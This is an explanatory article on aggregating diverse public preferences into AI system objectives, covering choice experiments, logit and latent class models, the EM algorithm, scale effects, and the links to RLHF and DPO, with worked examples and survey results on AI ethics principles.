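# Aggregating Heterogeneous Public Preferences into AI System Objectives

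## From many people's choices to one objective

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or shape decisions that affect many people at once, such as which hospital scan a specialist sees first or how long a traffic light stays red. Each decision trades one benefit against another, and the people affected disagree about how much weight each benefit should get. An AI system's *objective*, the quantity its designers build or train it to maximize, sets those weights.

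*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers a simple case in which software estimates the probability that a condition is present and a user decides whether to act. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from missing a real case. The user does best to act whenever the probability is at least F / (F + M). Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm will want to act at a probability of 10%, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad will want to wait for 50%. These two people can agree on every fact about a scan and still want different thresholds, and more medical data will not change that.

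This disagreement does little harm where each user can have a separate setting. But a hospital has one queue for its specialist, and a junction has one set of lights. For shared outcomes like these, the designers can combine everyone's preferences into one objective beforehand, or keep several objectives and specify how the system chooses among them, for instance by a vote or by protecting whichever group would do worst. If they do neither, the system will still act, and its actions will imply some ratio of F to M that nobody picked.

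### Asking people to choose

Designers need evidence of which trade-offs people would accept if they are to set the terms on any basis other than their own opinion. Researchers infer *revealed preferences* from choices with real consequences, such as what buyers pay for a house on a quiet street, and *stated preferences* from answers to hypothetical questions. The UK Department for Work and Pensions describes stated-preference questionnaires as a way to estimate what people would pay for an outcome, or what payment they would accept to put up with it.

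Revealed preferences are scarce for AI systems that do not exist yet, so most evidence about what people want from them has to come from surveys. Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, notes that hypothetical questions let such surveys cover a wide range of possible future changes, but also limit them because the choices remain hypothetical. The difference between what people choose in a survey and what they choose when the choice is real is called *hypothetical bias*, and its size has to be measured. Ofwat also distinguishes contingent valuation, which asks people directly what they would pay for a good, from choice experiments. Contingent valuation is simple, but unlike choice experiments, it does not estimate how people trade one part of a package against another.

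A *choice experiment* is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options whose features the researchers vary. The features are called *attributes*, their possible values are *levels*, and each question is a *choice task*. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* reports on a typical choice experiment. Participants chose between two bowel cancer screening programmes, which differed in six attributes with three levels each. For example, deaths from the cancer could be one, two or three per thousand people, and the preparation could be nothing, an enema, or two to four litres of liquid and no solid food.

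Six attributes with three levels each make 729 possible programmes and more than 265,000 possible pairs. The researchers selected 32 pairs, divided them into four blocks of eight, and gave each participant one block. They added a ninth pair in which one programme was clearly better, to check the quality of the answers. These numbers are ordinary for the method. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* reviewed 18 experiments, most of which had four to seven attributes, and 13 of which gave each respondent 10 to 14 tasks.

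The screening experiment had no *opt-out*, a way to choose none of the options. In *Stated preferences of adolescents and young adults for sexual and reproductive health*, a review of African health services, about half of the experiments let respondents decline, and the rest made them pick. It is hard to know what a refusal means or what a forced answer hides.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a choice experiment to measure how much users care about different ethical principles in AI systems. Respondents can call every principle very important when asked about each one separately, but choosing between two systems that are each better in some respects forces them to give something up.

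### From choices to weights

A series of answers shows more precisely than a single answer how a respondent weighs deaths against complications. Suppose a respondent would accept one or three extra complications per thousand patients to prevent one death, but not five. For this person, preventing a death is worth between three and five extra complications.

Real respondents are less tidy, and may answer the same question differently on different days. The standard remedy is the random utility model, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out step by step. Each option has a utility, a number for how good it is to the chooser. To this the model adds a random term, and the person picks whichever option has the higher total. If the random terms follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing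 A over B takes a simple form, the *logit model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

Here V is the utility without the random term. In a choice experiment, V is usually the sum of each attribute's level multiplied by its *utility weight*, which is the amount one unit of that attribute adds to or subtracts from V. Researchers then find the weights that make the answers they collected most probable. If preventing a death has a weight of 0.8 and preventing a complication has a weight of 0.2, preventing one death is worth as much as preventing four complications.

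The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding ten to every option's utility changes no choice, and the data cannot determine absolute levels. The overall size of the weights is also ambiguous, because large weights may reflect strong feelings or merely consistent answers. Analysts call this mixture *scale*. Ratios between weights do not depend on scale, so they are safer to report.

Some researchers doubt that people have stable utility weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives several reasons: preferences change with experience, the way a screen displays the options affects what people pick, and some behavioural economists have argued that preferences do not exist at all. The logit model also implies that someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*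 (2026) lists this among the assumptions that real preferences violate. It seems best to treat utility weights as a summary of how people chose under the conditions of one survey. They may still be the best guide available, but they do not measure anyone's welfare directly.

### Why an average can describe nobody

So far the weights have belonged to one person. Now suppose a city has self-driving buses and only their safety and speed matter, each measured in some convenient unit. For 60% of residents, safety has a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1. For the other 40%, the weights are reversed.

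The average weights are 2.2 for safety and 1.8 for speed, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. No resident's weights are close to that ratio. Suppose the operator could gain one unit of safety by giving up two units of speed. The majority would gain 3 − 2 = 1 and the minority would lose 5, while the average weights give a loss of 1.4. An objective built on the average would therefore reject a change that 60% of residents want. Rejecting it may be right, given how much the minority would lose, but only if one unit of utility means the same in both groups, which the survey does not guarantee.

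Fitting a single logit model to everyone's answers makes matters worse. Suppose residents choose between a bus that is one unit safer and a bus that is one unit faster. The formula above implies that members of the majority choose the safer bus 88% of the time and members of the minority 12%, so the safer bus gets about 58% of all choices. A model with one set of weights can reproduce that 58% only by making the two buses almost equal in utility, with a difference of 0.31. Residents then appear nearly indifferent, although all of them care a good deal about which bus they get.

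Asking each person repeatedly can expose the mistake, because most people in this city give nearly the same answer every time, while nearly indifferent people would give mixed answers. Latent class choice models use such patterns to sort respondents into groups and estimate separate weights for each group.

### Language models as choice models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also estimate preferences from choices. After a model has learned to predict text and to follow instructions, annotators compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these picks the developers train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a score, by adjusting it until the preferred responses score higher than the rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving far from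 where it started. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the reward model's score serves as the objective. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. Under the penalty, the ideal language model multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of reward divided by k, where k is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this around gives the difference in reward between two responses from probabilities alone:

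r(A) − r(B) = k × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]

where p₀ is a response's probability before this training and p its probability afterwards. The rescaling factor is the same for both responses and cancels. Developers can put this expression into the logit formula in place of a reward difference and fit the language model to the annotators' picks directly.

The statistical core is the same as in a choice experiment. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a reward model of this kind is a binary logit, with reward in place of utility. In a choice experiment, anyone can read the trade-offs from the weights on a handful of named attributes. The trade-offs are harder to see in a reward model, because it scores whole texts using the parameters of a large network.

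It also usually has one set of preferences for everybody. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption that annotators are interchangeable, and that when two of them disagree, at least one has made a noisy report of a shared truth. This is reasonable for some prompts. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, and few annotators would prefer the rude answer to the polite one. But where people's values differ, the assumption treats their disagreement as measurement error. Some developers discard the disagreement even earlier, by keeping only the majority's label for each pair of responses. Rawat notes that DPO does not solve this problem, because it changes how the reward enters the calculation, not whose preferences count.

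Lambert describes RLHF as one of several methods now used in this stage of training, along with training on tasks with checkable answers. AI models now supply some of the feedback. The proportion of human to AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public, which makes it harder to establish whose choices a model reflects.

### Two literatures

Choice modelling is the much older tradition. According to Zeng and colleagues, it was first used to describe how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and how they choose urban transport. The economist Daniel McFadden formalised random utility models in 1974. *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* credits Louviere and Woodworth with pioneering the choice experiment, which developed mainly in Australia from the late 1970s, and Propper with introducing it to health economics.

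Preference learning in machine learning descends largely from control engineering and the psychology of reward. Rawat contrasts economists, who put most of their effort into estimating what people want and treat the best policy as following from that, with engineers, who traditionally take the objective as given and ask how to compute a policy that achieves it. With RLHF, engineers also have to estimate the objective first.

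The literatures on discrete choice and language model alignment have begun to cite each other. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) claims to be the first work to apply discrete choice theory to language model alignment, which is true only if one excludes the pairwise logit that the field had used for years. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) places its method in the tradition that began with McFadden. *MixDPO* (2026) also cites McFadden, along with work on the mixed logit, a model in which utility weights vary from person to person. In the other direction, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used the random utility model in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* to estimate the risk attitudes of twelve language models. Rawat still describes the work connecting the two fields as an emerging literature of working papers, with no settled textbook account.

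### Four steps, four kinds of error

Getting from many people's choices to a working system takes four steps: ask people, estimate the groups, combine the groups, and build the result into the system. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching materials, divides the work similarly into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision.

When researchers ask people what they want, the answers may be inaccurate or come from the wrong people. Stanford's running example is an AI assistant for reviewers at a large scientific conference. If its developers ask more questions of the reviewers who write the longest reviews, they will hear mainly from people with time to spare, and the assistant will suit those people best. The data are also distorted when people give up nothing by answering or can't decline to answer.

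If the model used to estimate the groups is wrong, more data does not help. Rawat simulated a worker who compares careers by pay and by amenities such as flexibility and the commute. A simple choice model with the right attributes led to decisions worth 99.9% of the best attainable value after 25 comparisons. A model that ignored differences in amenities stayed at about 91%, even after 5,000 comparisons. Assuming there is one group when there are two is the same kind of mistake.

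Combining several groups' utilities into one ranking or objective requires an *aggregation rule*. No survey of trade-offs can settle which rule is fair. The typical mistake is to adopt one without noticing. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, already works as an implicit aggregation rule whenever the training data come from people who disagree.

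Building the result into a system can magnify earlier errors. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization turns a small gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour. Suppose a language model advises the bus operator in the invented city. It starts out equally likely to recommend the safer or the faster bus, then trains on the pooled reward difference of 0.31. With a penalty strength k of 1, it recommends the safer bus 58% of the time, in line with residents' choices. With k at 0.1, it does so 96% of the time, so its advice rarely reflects the view of the two in five residents who choose the faster bus.

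Designers can also add preferences at the wrong stage. Gans compares building people's preferences into a predictor's loss function with training the predictor only to estimate probabilities accurately and applying the preferences afterwards. Under the conditions of his model, the second approach is at least as good for every decision problem, because weighting by preferences during training can erase distinctions that another group or a later objective would need. The first approach can do better when users find it too much work to turn probabilities into decisions themselves.

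## How a latent class choice model finds groups

A latent class choice model is a logit model with several sets of utility weights instead of one. Each set belongs to a *latent class*, a group of people with similar weights. Researchers cannot observe the classes, so they infer them from people's choices. The fitted model gives each class's weights and its *class share*, the estimated fraction of the population in it. It also gives each respondent a *membership probability* for each class, which is the probability that they belong to it given their choices.

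### From weights to probabilities

The logit formula extends from two options to any number. If V(j) is again the sum of option j's attribute levels, each multiplied by its utility weight, the probability of choosing j is

P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + …]

with one term below the line for each option on offer. Train (2012), in *Logit*, a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, puts the model's popularity down to this closed form, which a computer can evaluate directly. The psychologist Duncan Luce first derived the formula from assumptions about choice probabilities, and the economist Jacob Marschak then showed that it is consistent with people maximizing utility.

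The logit's convenient formula is also restrictive. Dividing P(j) by P(k) leaves exp(V(j) − V(k)), so the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. Greene and Hensher (2002) call this property the logit's most notable shortcoming and give it as one reason for wanting a more flexible model. Their paper, *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, is the working-paper version of a 2003 article that became a standard reference.

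### A separate set of weights for each class

The latent class model uses the logit formula above within each class. Each class c has its own weights, and so its own utility V(j) for each option j. The formula then gives P(j | c), the probability that a member of class c chooses j.

Researchers do not know anyone's class, but they do see each person answer several choice tasks. Given the class, the model treats the answers as independent, so their probabilities multiply. Averaging over the classes, with the class shares s(c) as weights, gives the probability of the whole sequence:

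P(answers) = Σ s(c) × P(answer 1 | c) × P(answer 2 | c) × … , summed over all classes c

The model multiplies the probabilities of one person's answers before averaging across classes, because a person stays in the same class throughout the survey.

Suppose there are two classes, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Each task sets a safer option against a faster one. Members of the first class choose the safer option with probability 0.8, and members of the second choose it with probability 0.3. Overall, the safer option gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of choices. If everyone were alike and chose it 60% of the time, 0.6³, or about 22%, of respondents would make three safe choices in a row. With two classes, 0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.3³, or about 32%, would do so. About 14% would make three fast choices in a row, compared with 6% if everyone were alike. The model can detect the classes from this surplus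 of consistent respondents. If each person had answered only one of these tasks, a model with one class would fit the data as well as a model with two.

Greene and Hensher say the independence assumption may be a strong one when the same person answers a series of survey questions. A respondent who misunderstands an attribute in the first task will probably misunderstand it in the tenth, and a misreading that several respondents share may then appear in the model's results as a preference.

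Classes also weaken the restriction on probability ratios. In the invented city with self-driving buses, 60% of residents give safety a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, and the other 40% have the reverse. The safer bus gets 58% of choices. Then the operator adds a second fast bus identical to the first. A one-class logit must keep the same ratio between the probabilities of choosing the safer bus and each fast bus, so it predicts that the safer bus's share will fall to 40%. The two-class model predicts 50%, because most of the majority would not take either fast bus. If residents regard the two fast buses as one option, the safer bus should keep its 58%, so the classes remove about half of the error. The remaining error comes from the logit formula inside each class.

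### Working out who belongs where

Once the model has weights and shares, Bayes' theorem gives the membership probabilities:

P(class c | answers) = s(c) × P(answers | c) / P(answers)

With the numbers above, someone who makes one safe choice belongs to the first class with probability 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. After three safe choices, the probability is 0.3072 / 0.3180, or about 0.97. The effect of each choice is easier to see in the odds of belonging to the first class, which start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Each safe choice multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, and each fast choice multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Two safe choices and one fast choice therefore give a probability of about 0.75, slightly lower than after one safe choice.

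Papers use different names for these quantities. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021), which uses the model to represent moral disagreement inside an AI system, calls the class share the "class membership probability". This is the probability, before looking at a person's answers, that the person belongs to the class.

Greene and Hensher also estimate an individual's weights by averaging the class weights in proportion to that person's membership probabilities. In the bus city, someone with a 0.8 probability of belonging to the safety-minded majority would get a safety weight of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. This is a reasonable summary of what the researchers know, but in the model the person's weight is either 3 or 1.

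### Age, income and attitudes

So far the class shares have been the same for everyone, but they can also depend on personal traits such as age or income. The usual way to allow this is a second logit model, in which the classes are the "options" and the traits are the explanatory variables. One class serves as the reference, with all its coefficients set to zero, because only differences between the classes' coefficients affect the shares.

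Suppose the log of the odds of belonging to the safety-minded class is −0.5 + 0.02 × age. The share is then 50% among 25-year-olds and 71% among 70-year-olds. If a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old each make one safe choice, their probabilities of belonging to the class rise to 0.73 and 0.87. They gave the same answer but get different estimates because of their ages. This is statistically sound if the relationship with age is real, but an AI developer who uses the estimates to treat individuals differently should know that age affects them.

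Attitudes are harder to include than age. People report them with error, and whatever makes someone say that safety matters to them may also affect their choices directly. Hybrid choice models handle this by estimating attitudes and choices together, but they are complex and take a lot of computing time. Vij and Hess (2026), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, tried a simpler procedure. They estimated the classes without the attitude questions, then calculated each class's average answer to each question, weighting respondents by their probability of belonging to that class. In two applications, to working from home and to COVID-19 vaccines, the full hybrid models explained little more and took much more effort to estimate. The simpler procedure cannot show that an attitude causes a choice, so Vij and Hess present the results as descriptions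 of which attitudes go with which class.

### Estimating weights and shares

The best estimates are the weights and shares that make the observed answers most probable. Finding them directly is awkward because every class's weights affect every respondent's probability. But if researchers knew who was in which class, they could fit an ordinary logit to each class separately, and if they knew the weights and shares, they could calculate the memberships with the formula above. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between these two easier problems. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, sets it out for choice data in steps that amount to the following:

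1. Guess. Fix the number of classes, give them starting shares, and give each class different starting weights.
2. Use the current weights and shares to compute every respondent's membership probability for every class.
3. Re-estimate. A class's new share is the average of its membership probabilities over all respondents. Its new weights come from an ordinary logit fitted to everyone's answers, with each respondent's answers counted in proportion to their membership probability for that class.
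4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In a very small example survey, ten residents each choose five times between a safer and a faster bus. Six take the safer bus four times out of five, and the other four take it once. Because there is only one kind of choice, each class's weights reduce to a single number, the probability of taking the safer bus. The estimation starts with equal class shares and a bad guess at these probabilities, 0.6 in class 1 and 0.5 in class 2.

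Under this guess, the six safety-minded residents belong to class 1 with probability 0.62, and the other four with probability 0.33. Re-estimating with these probabilities moves the two classes apart, to 0.64 and 0.47. This makes the next round of memberships more decisive, which separates the classes further. After six rounds the classes are at 0.79 and 0.22, and they settle at 0.79 and 0.21, with 60% of residents in class 1. They stop just short of 0.8 and 0.2 because the algorithm never assigns anyone entirely to one class. Someone who usually prefers the faster bus could still take the safer one four times by chance.

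If both classes instead start at 0.5, every resident has a membership probability of one half, and both classes get the same re-estimate of 0.56. Nothing changes in later rounds, so both classes describe the average resident. Train warns against identical starting values for this reason, and suggests splitting the sample into as many parts as there are classes and fitting a logit to each part. The parts only have to give different starting weights, so they don't need to approximate the classes.

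Different starting weights still do not guarantee the best answer. The algorithm climbs towards a higher likelihood (the probability of the observed answers) and stops at a peak, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere that divides people into different classes. Greene and Hensher found good starting values crucial. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. The algorithm can also slow down near a peak, so a small change between rounds does not prove that it has reached one. Train ran 50 rounds for every model as a precaution, although the last ten barely improved the fit.

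The algorithm does not choose the number of classes, and choosing it raises separate problems. Researchers also use the algorithm to train on comparisons from people of unknown type, replacing each class's logit with a language model.

### Reading trade-offs from the weights

A utility weight means little alone, but two weights from the same class give a trade-off. Suppose an option becomes slower by some number of minutes and cheaper by some number of dollars. Its utility stays the same if

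(weight of a minute) × (minutes added) + (weight of a dollar) × (change in cost) = 0

and so the fall in cost that makes up for one extra minute is the weight of a minute divided by the weight of a dollar. The same division works for any two attributes. If each traffic death a year has a weight of −0.12 and each minute on the daily commute a weight of −0.04, members of the class would accept up to three more minutes to prevent one death a year. If a percentage point of diagnostic accuracy has a weight of 0.05 and a dollar a weight of −0.02, accuracy is worth $2.50 a point to them.

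Greene and Hensher estimated such trade-offs from interviews with 274 drivers in New Zealand. Each driver considered 16 sets of roads for a long trip. The roads had two lanes, four lanes, or four lanes with a grass strip down the middle. They also varied in free-flowing and slowed travel time, running cost, toll, how winding they were, and how much of the trip the driver would spend with another vehicle close behind. A model with three classes fitted best of those they tried. The table gives the results for travel time on two-lane roads, with the last column in New Zealand dollars.

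| | Share of drivers | Weight of a minute | Weight of a dollar | Value of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 32% | −0.0089 | −0.157 | 3.39 |
| Class 2 | 27% | −0.0090 | −0.074 | 7.33 |
| Class 3 | 41% | −0.0051 | −0.245 | 1.26 |
| One-class logit | 100% | −0.0054 | −0.129 | 2.52 |

Members of the first two classes give time almost the same weight, but those in class 2 would pay more than twice as much to save an hour because they give money about half as much weight. Comparing the time weights alone would miss this difference. Members of class 2 also mind being followed closely far more. They would pay about 42 cents to cut the share of the trip spent that way by one percentage point, compared with about 6 cents for members of class 1.

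A ratio of weights is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. In the survey of car buyers that Train used to test the EM algorithm, a model with eight classes put 7% of people in a class with a positive weight on the purchase price. Taken literally, that weight means they would rather pay more, so a willingness to pay calculated for them would be meaningless. They may have ignored the price or taken it as a sign of quality.

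### Why strong preferences and consistent answers look alike

As noted in the previous section, the overall size of a set of weights is ambiguous. If every option's utility doubles, including the random part, the best option stays the best and the person's choice doesn't change. A person with weights b and half the usual noise therefore chooses exactly like a person with weights 2b and the usual noise. For a member of the bus city's majority, the safer bus has a utility 2 higher than the faster one, so they choose it 88% of the time. Either doubling the weights or halving the noise raises this to 98%.

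In symbols, the logit contains a scale factor m that is larger when the noise is smaller:

P(j) = exp(m × V(j)) / Σ exp(m × V(k)), summed over all options k

The weights enter only as the products m × b. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that the usual practice of setting m to 1 reflects the fact that only the product can be estimated. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, shows that all options become equally likely as m approaches zero, and that the person always chooses the option with the highest V as m grows without limit. Trade-offs do not depend on m because it cancels in a ratio of two weights.

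Choices can be "noisy" in this sense even when people make them carefully. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* that some people respond more than others to things the researchers left out of the model. These people's choices look random to the researchers, and their estimated weights come out small.

This creates two problems for latent classes. The first is that the algorithm can split people by consistency instead of by preference. A class with weights of 3 and 1 and a class with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make the same trade-off, and differ only in how reliably their members follow it. Sawtooth Software's *Scale Constraints*, a page of a survey software manual, cites work by Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt on this outcome. Comparing ratios is a useful check, because if two classes differed only in consistency, all the weights of one would be the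 same multiple of the other's. The New Zealand classes must differ in more than consistency, because from class 1 to class 3 the weight on a dollar grows by more than half, while the weight on a minute of two-lane driving shrinks by about two fifths.

The second problem arises when designers add the classes' utilities together to form an objective. In the bus city, weighting by class shares gave 2.2 for safety and 1.8 for speed. Suppose the minority keeps the same trade-offs but answers twice as consistently. Its estimated weights become 2 for safety and 6 for speed, and the share-weighted averages become 2.6 for safety and 3.0 for speed. The objective now favours speed, but the class shares and trade-off ratios are unchanged, so designers could not find the reason by looking at those alone.

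Several researchers have tried to estimate scale separately. Magidson (2018) recommends *scale-adjusted* latent classes, in which people with the same preferences can differ in a factor that multiplies all their weights. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) started from the argument that much of the apparent variety in people's weights is a pure scale effect, and tested models with and without that effect on ten data sets.

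Hess and Rose accept that people differ in scale but reject the claim that these models can measure it. They argue that the models fit better because they allow more flexible patterns of weights, whatever causes those patterns. Hess and Train give the example of programmes that encourage people to buy efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans. This could be because they care about upfront costs or because they choose more consistently in general, while some buyers' dislike of borrowing weakens the correlation. The data show only the overall correlation between the two weights, so no model can separate its causes. Hess and Train say this also applies to scale-adjusted latent class models.

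Their argument seems right, since it follows from the algebra rather than from any particular data set. Scale-adjusted classes may still give a clearer description by grouping people with the same ratios, but calling the extra factor "scale" is an assumption. The argument does not apply where researchers have other evidence of consistency. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie scale to something measured about the respondent or the survey, and they think a separate set of measurements could also help. They caution, though, that such models can still mistake unmodelled differences in preference for differences in scale.

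### Other ways to model disagreement

A one-class logit is quick to estimate and needs few answers. It is adequate when people largely agree but can mislead when they do not, as in the bus city example.

The *mixed logit* lets every person have different weights. It assumes that the weights follow a continuous distribution across the population, often a normal one, and estimates its mean and spread. The probability of someone's answers is then an average over all possible weights, whereas the latent class model averages over a few sets. This average is an integral with no closed form, so software approximates it by simulation (Choice Modelling Academy, 2025, course slides). It draws many sets of weights at random from the distribution, computes the probability of the answers under each, and takes the mean.

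McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely. The theorem does not specify which distribution of weights to use, however, and the usual ones all have drawbacks. In Train's car survey, 508 recent buyers of new cars in Southern California each ranked their own car and two alternative-fuel cars in ten tasks. A mixed logit with normally distributed weights gave the purchase price an average weight of −4.2 with a standard deviation of 5.0, which implies that about 20% of buyers prefer to pay more. A lognormal distribution rules out weights with the wrong sign, but it gives some people implausibly large weights, and it fitted this survey considerably worse.

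A latent class model doesn't require choosing a distribution, since each class's weights can take any value, but it needs many parameters. Train's one-class logit had a log-likelihood of −7,885 (higher is better). The mixed logit, which spreads weights continuously, had −6,318, and latent class models with 5, 8 and 30 classes had −6,412, −6,254 and −5,953. Both ways of allowing for differences between people improved the fit greatly, and the gap between them is smaller. The mixed logit used 14 parameters and the eight-class model 63. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters heavily, the mixed logit does better, scoring about 12,720 against 12,900 for the best latent class model (lower is better). Under the milder Akaike criterion, latent class models do better, and the best number of classes is 25.

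The choice of model can also change the answer to a practical question. For New Zealand's two-lane roads, the average value of an hour saved was NZ$2.52 in the one-class logit and NZ$7.36 in the mixed logit, while averaging the three latent classes by their shares gives about NZ$3.57. When Greene and Hensher simulated a 50% rise in travel time on those roads, the roads' share of choices fell by 9.3 percentage points in the mixed logit and 3.0 in the latent class model. The latent class model fitted better overall, but the mixed logit was at a disadvantage because only its time weights could vary between drivers, and Greene and Hensher kept those weights from changing sign by using a triangular distribution whose spread had to equal its mean. Train later criticized this kind of distribution as possibly too restrictive. Greene and Hensher declined to say which model was better and recommended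 estimating more than one, which is also good advice for anyone who intends to build such a number into an AI system.

*Hierarchical Bayesian* models usually assume, like a mixed logit, that individual weights come from a common distribution, but they estimate that distribution differently. They start with prior probabilities for the population's mean and spread, then repeatedly draw plausible values for everyone's weights and for the population's distribution, using each to update the other. Train's textbook covers the main simulation methods. The shared distribution is especially useful when researchers want estimates for individuals. If a resident chose the safer bus in all five tasks, an estimate from those answers alone would put an infinite weight on safety, because a larger weight always fits better. The population's distribution pulls the estimate back to a believable size, with the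 strongest effect on people who answered the fewest questions. However, it can also pull estimates for members of a small, unusual group towards those of a majority they have little in common with.

Latent classes are practical for an AI system that acts for many people because they produce a short list of positions. Martinho and colleagues chose them because consulting every individual preference could be too slow for a system that must decide in a split second, while averaging everyone into one profile could lose minority views. A short list is also easier for the public to inspect. In Train's eight-class model, for example, the largest class, with 25% of buyers, preferred the conventional car even when an alternative had identical attributes, and a class of 12% cared far more about the purchase price than any other class did.

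But the classes in these descriptions may not be real groups. Greene's lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, give two interpretations of latent classes. The population may consist of separate groups, or the classes may approximate weights that vary smoothly. In the second case the boundaries are artificial, and moving from 8 classes to 25 redraws them. Train found that the overall distributions of weights in the 8-class and 25-class models were fairly similar, but the estimates for individual classes were much less precise. The first class's weight on purchase price was −2.4 with a standard error of 7.0, while the average weight over all classes was −3.7 with a standard error of 0.5. Part of that imprecision is an artefact, because the numbering of the classes is arbitrary and two classes can swap numbers when the analyst repeats the estimation on a resampled data set. Still, an aggregation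 rule that uses only the overall distribution of weights relies on more stable estimates than one that gives each class a vote or a veto.

Some models combine the approaches. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity*, a later article by Greene and Hensher, lets weights vary between people within each class, so members of a class are similar but not identical. Other methods find groups without a logit. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, measures how far apart two people are by the number of pairs of options they rank in opposite order. Purchases rarely reveal a complete ranking, so Surana calculates the smallest and largest distances between households that are consistent with their purchases, then groups households that are close together. In data on American households, these groups predicted spending more accurately than groups based on observed characteristics.

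## What surveys of public choices about AI have found

Some surveys ask people which AI product they would rather have, such as a medical system that explains its conclusions or one that costs less. Others ask what an AI system should do, such as whom a car should protect in a crash. Only the second kind bears directly on a system's objective, because an objective has to rank the system's possible actions. Suppose patients would pay $2 for each extra percentage point of accuracy in software that reads scans. A hospital might buy better software on that basis, but it cannot use the figure to decide when the software should raise an alarm, because an accuracy score counts false alarms and missed cases equally.

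The product a person wants can also conflict with how they think such products should make decisions. Someone might want to own a car that puts its passengers first, but think that cars in general should protect whoever is in most danger. A designer who treated buyers' wishes as evidence of how cars should behave would build in a rule that the buyers reject. Preferences about products are still useful because they can set conditions for using a system at all and show how far people disagree.

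### Eleven principles in four countries

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* reports an experiment on how people choose between AI products. Benjamin Carroll and colleagues took 11 ethical principles from a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines and recruited 829 people online in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined being a patient, a loan applicant or a student, then made 11 choices, each between two AI systems. Each system displayed four of the principles, with a brief explanation of each. "Responsibility", for example, meant that the developers accept legal liability for malfunctions and have a policy that supports whistle-blowers. The published example of a choice task has no option to choose neither system.

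In a one-class logit model, privacy had the highest weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Sustainability and solidarity had the lowest. The weights are small. If one system offered privacy and an otherwise identical system offered solidarity, the model predicts that 56% of people would choose the one with privacy.

The one-class model also explains very little. Its rho-squared, a measure of fit that is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.027. Across the 9,119 choices, the model gave the option people chose a typical probability of 51%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Carroll and colleagues call this fit acceptable, but that seems too favorable.

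A latent class model with four classes fitted better, with a rho-squared of 0.073, but the typical probability it assigned to the option a respondent chose was still only 53%. The table uses the researchers' labels for the classes and gives each class's share of the sample and its weights for five of the principles, with solidarity fixed at zero.

| Class | Share | Privacy | Justice and fairness | Transparency | Avoiding harm | Responsibility |
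|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 2.08 | 0.71 |

Privacy ranks first in only one of the four classes, which contains 13% of the sample. The moderates put fairness first and give privacy less than half as much weight. The one-class result that users value privacy most therefore comes largely from a small group that feels very strongly about it.

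The largest class showed no clear preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI, and that regulation and legal liability might satisfy them. A weight of 0.10 is weak evidence for this, since it implies that members would choose responsibility over solidarity only about 52% of the time. Many members may have paid little attention to the principles, which would be a reason to trust such groupings less.

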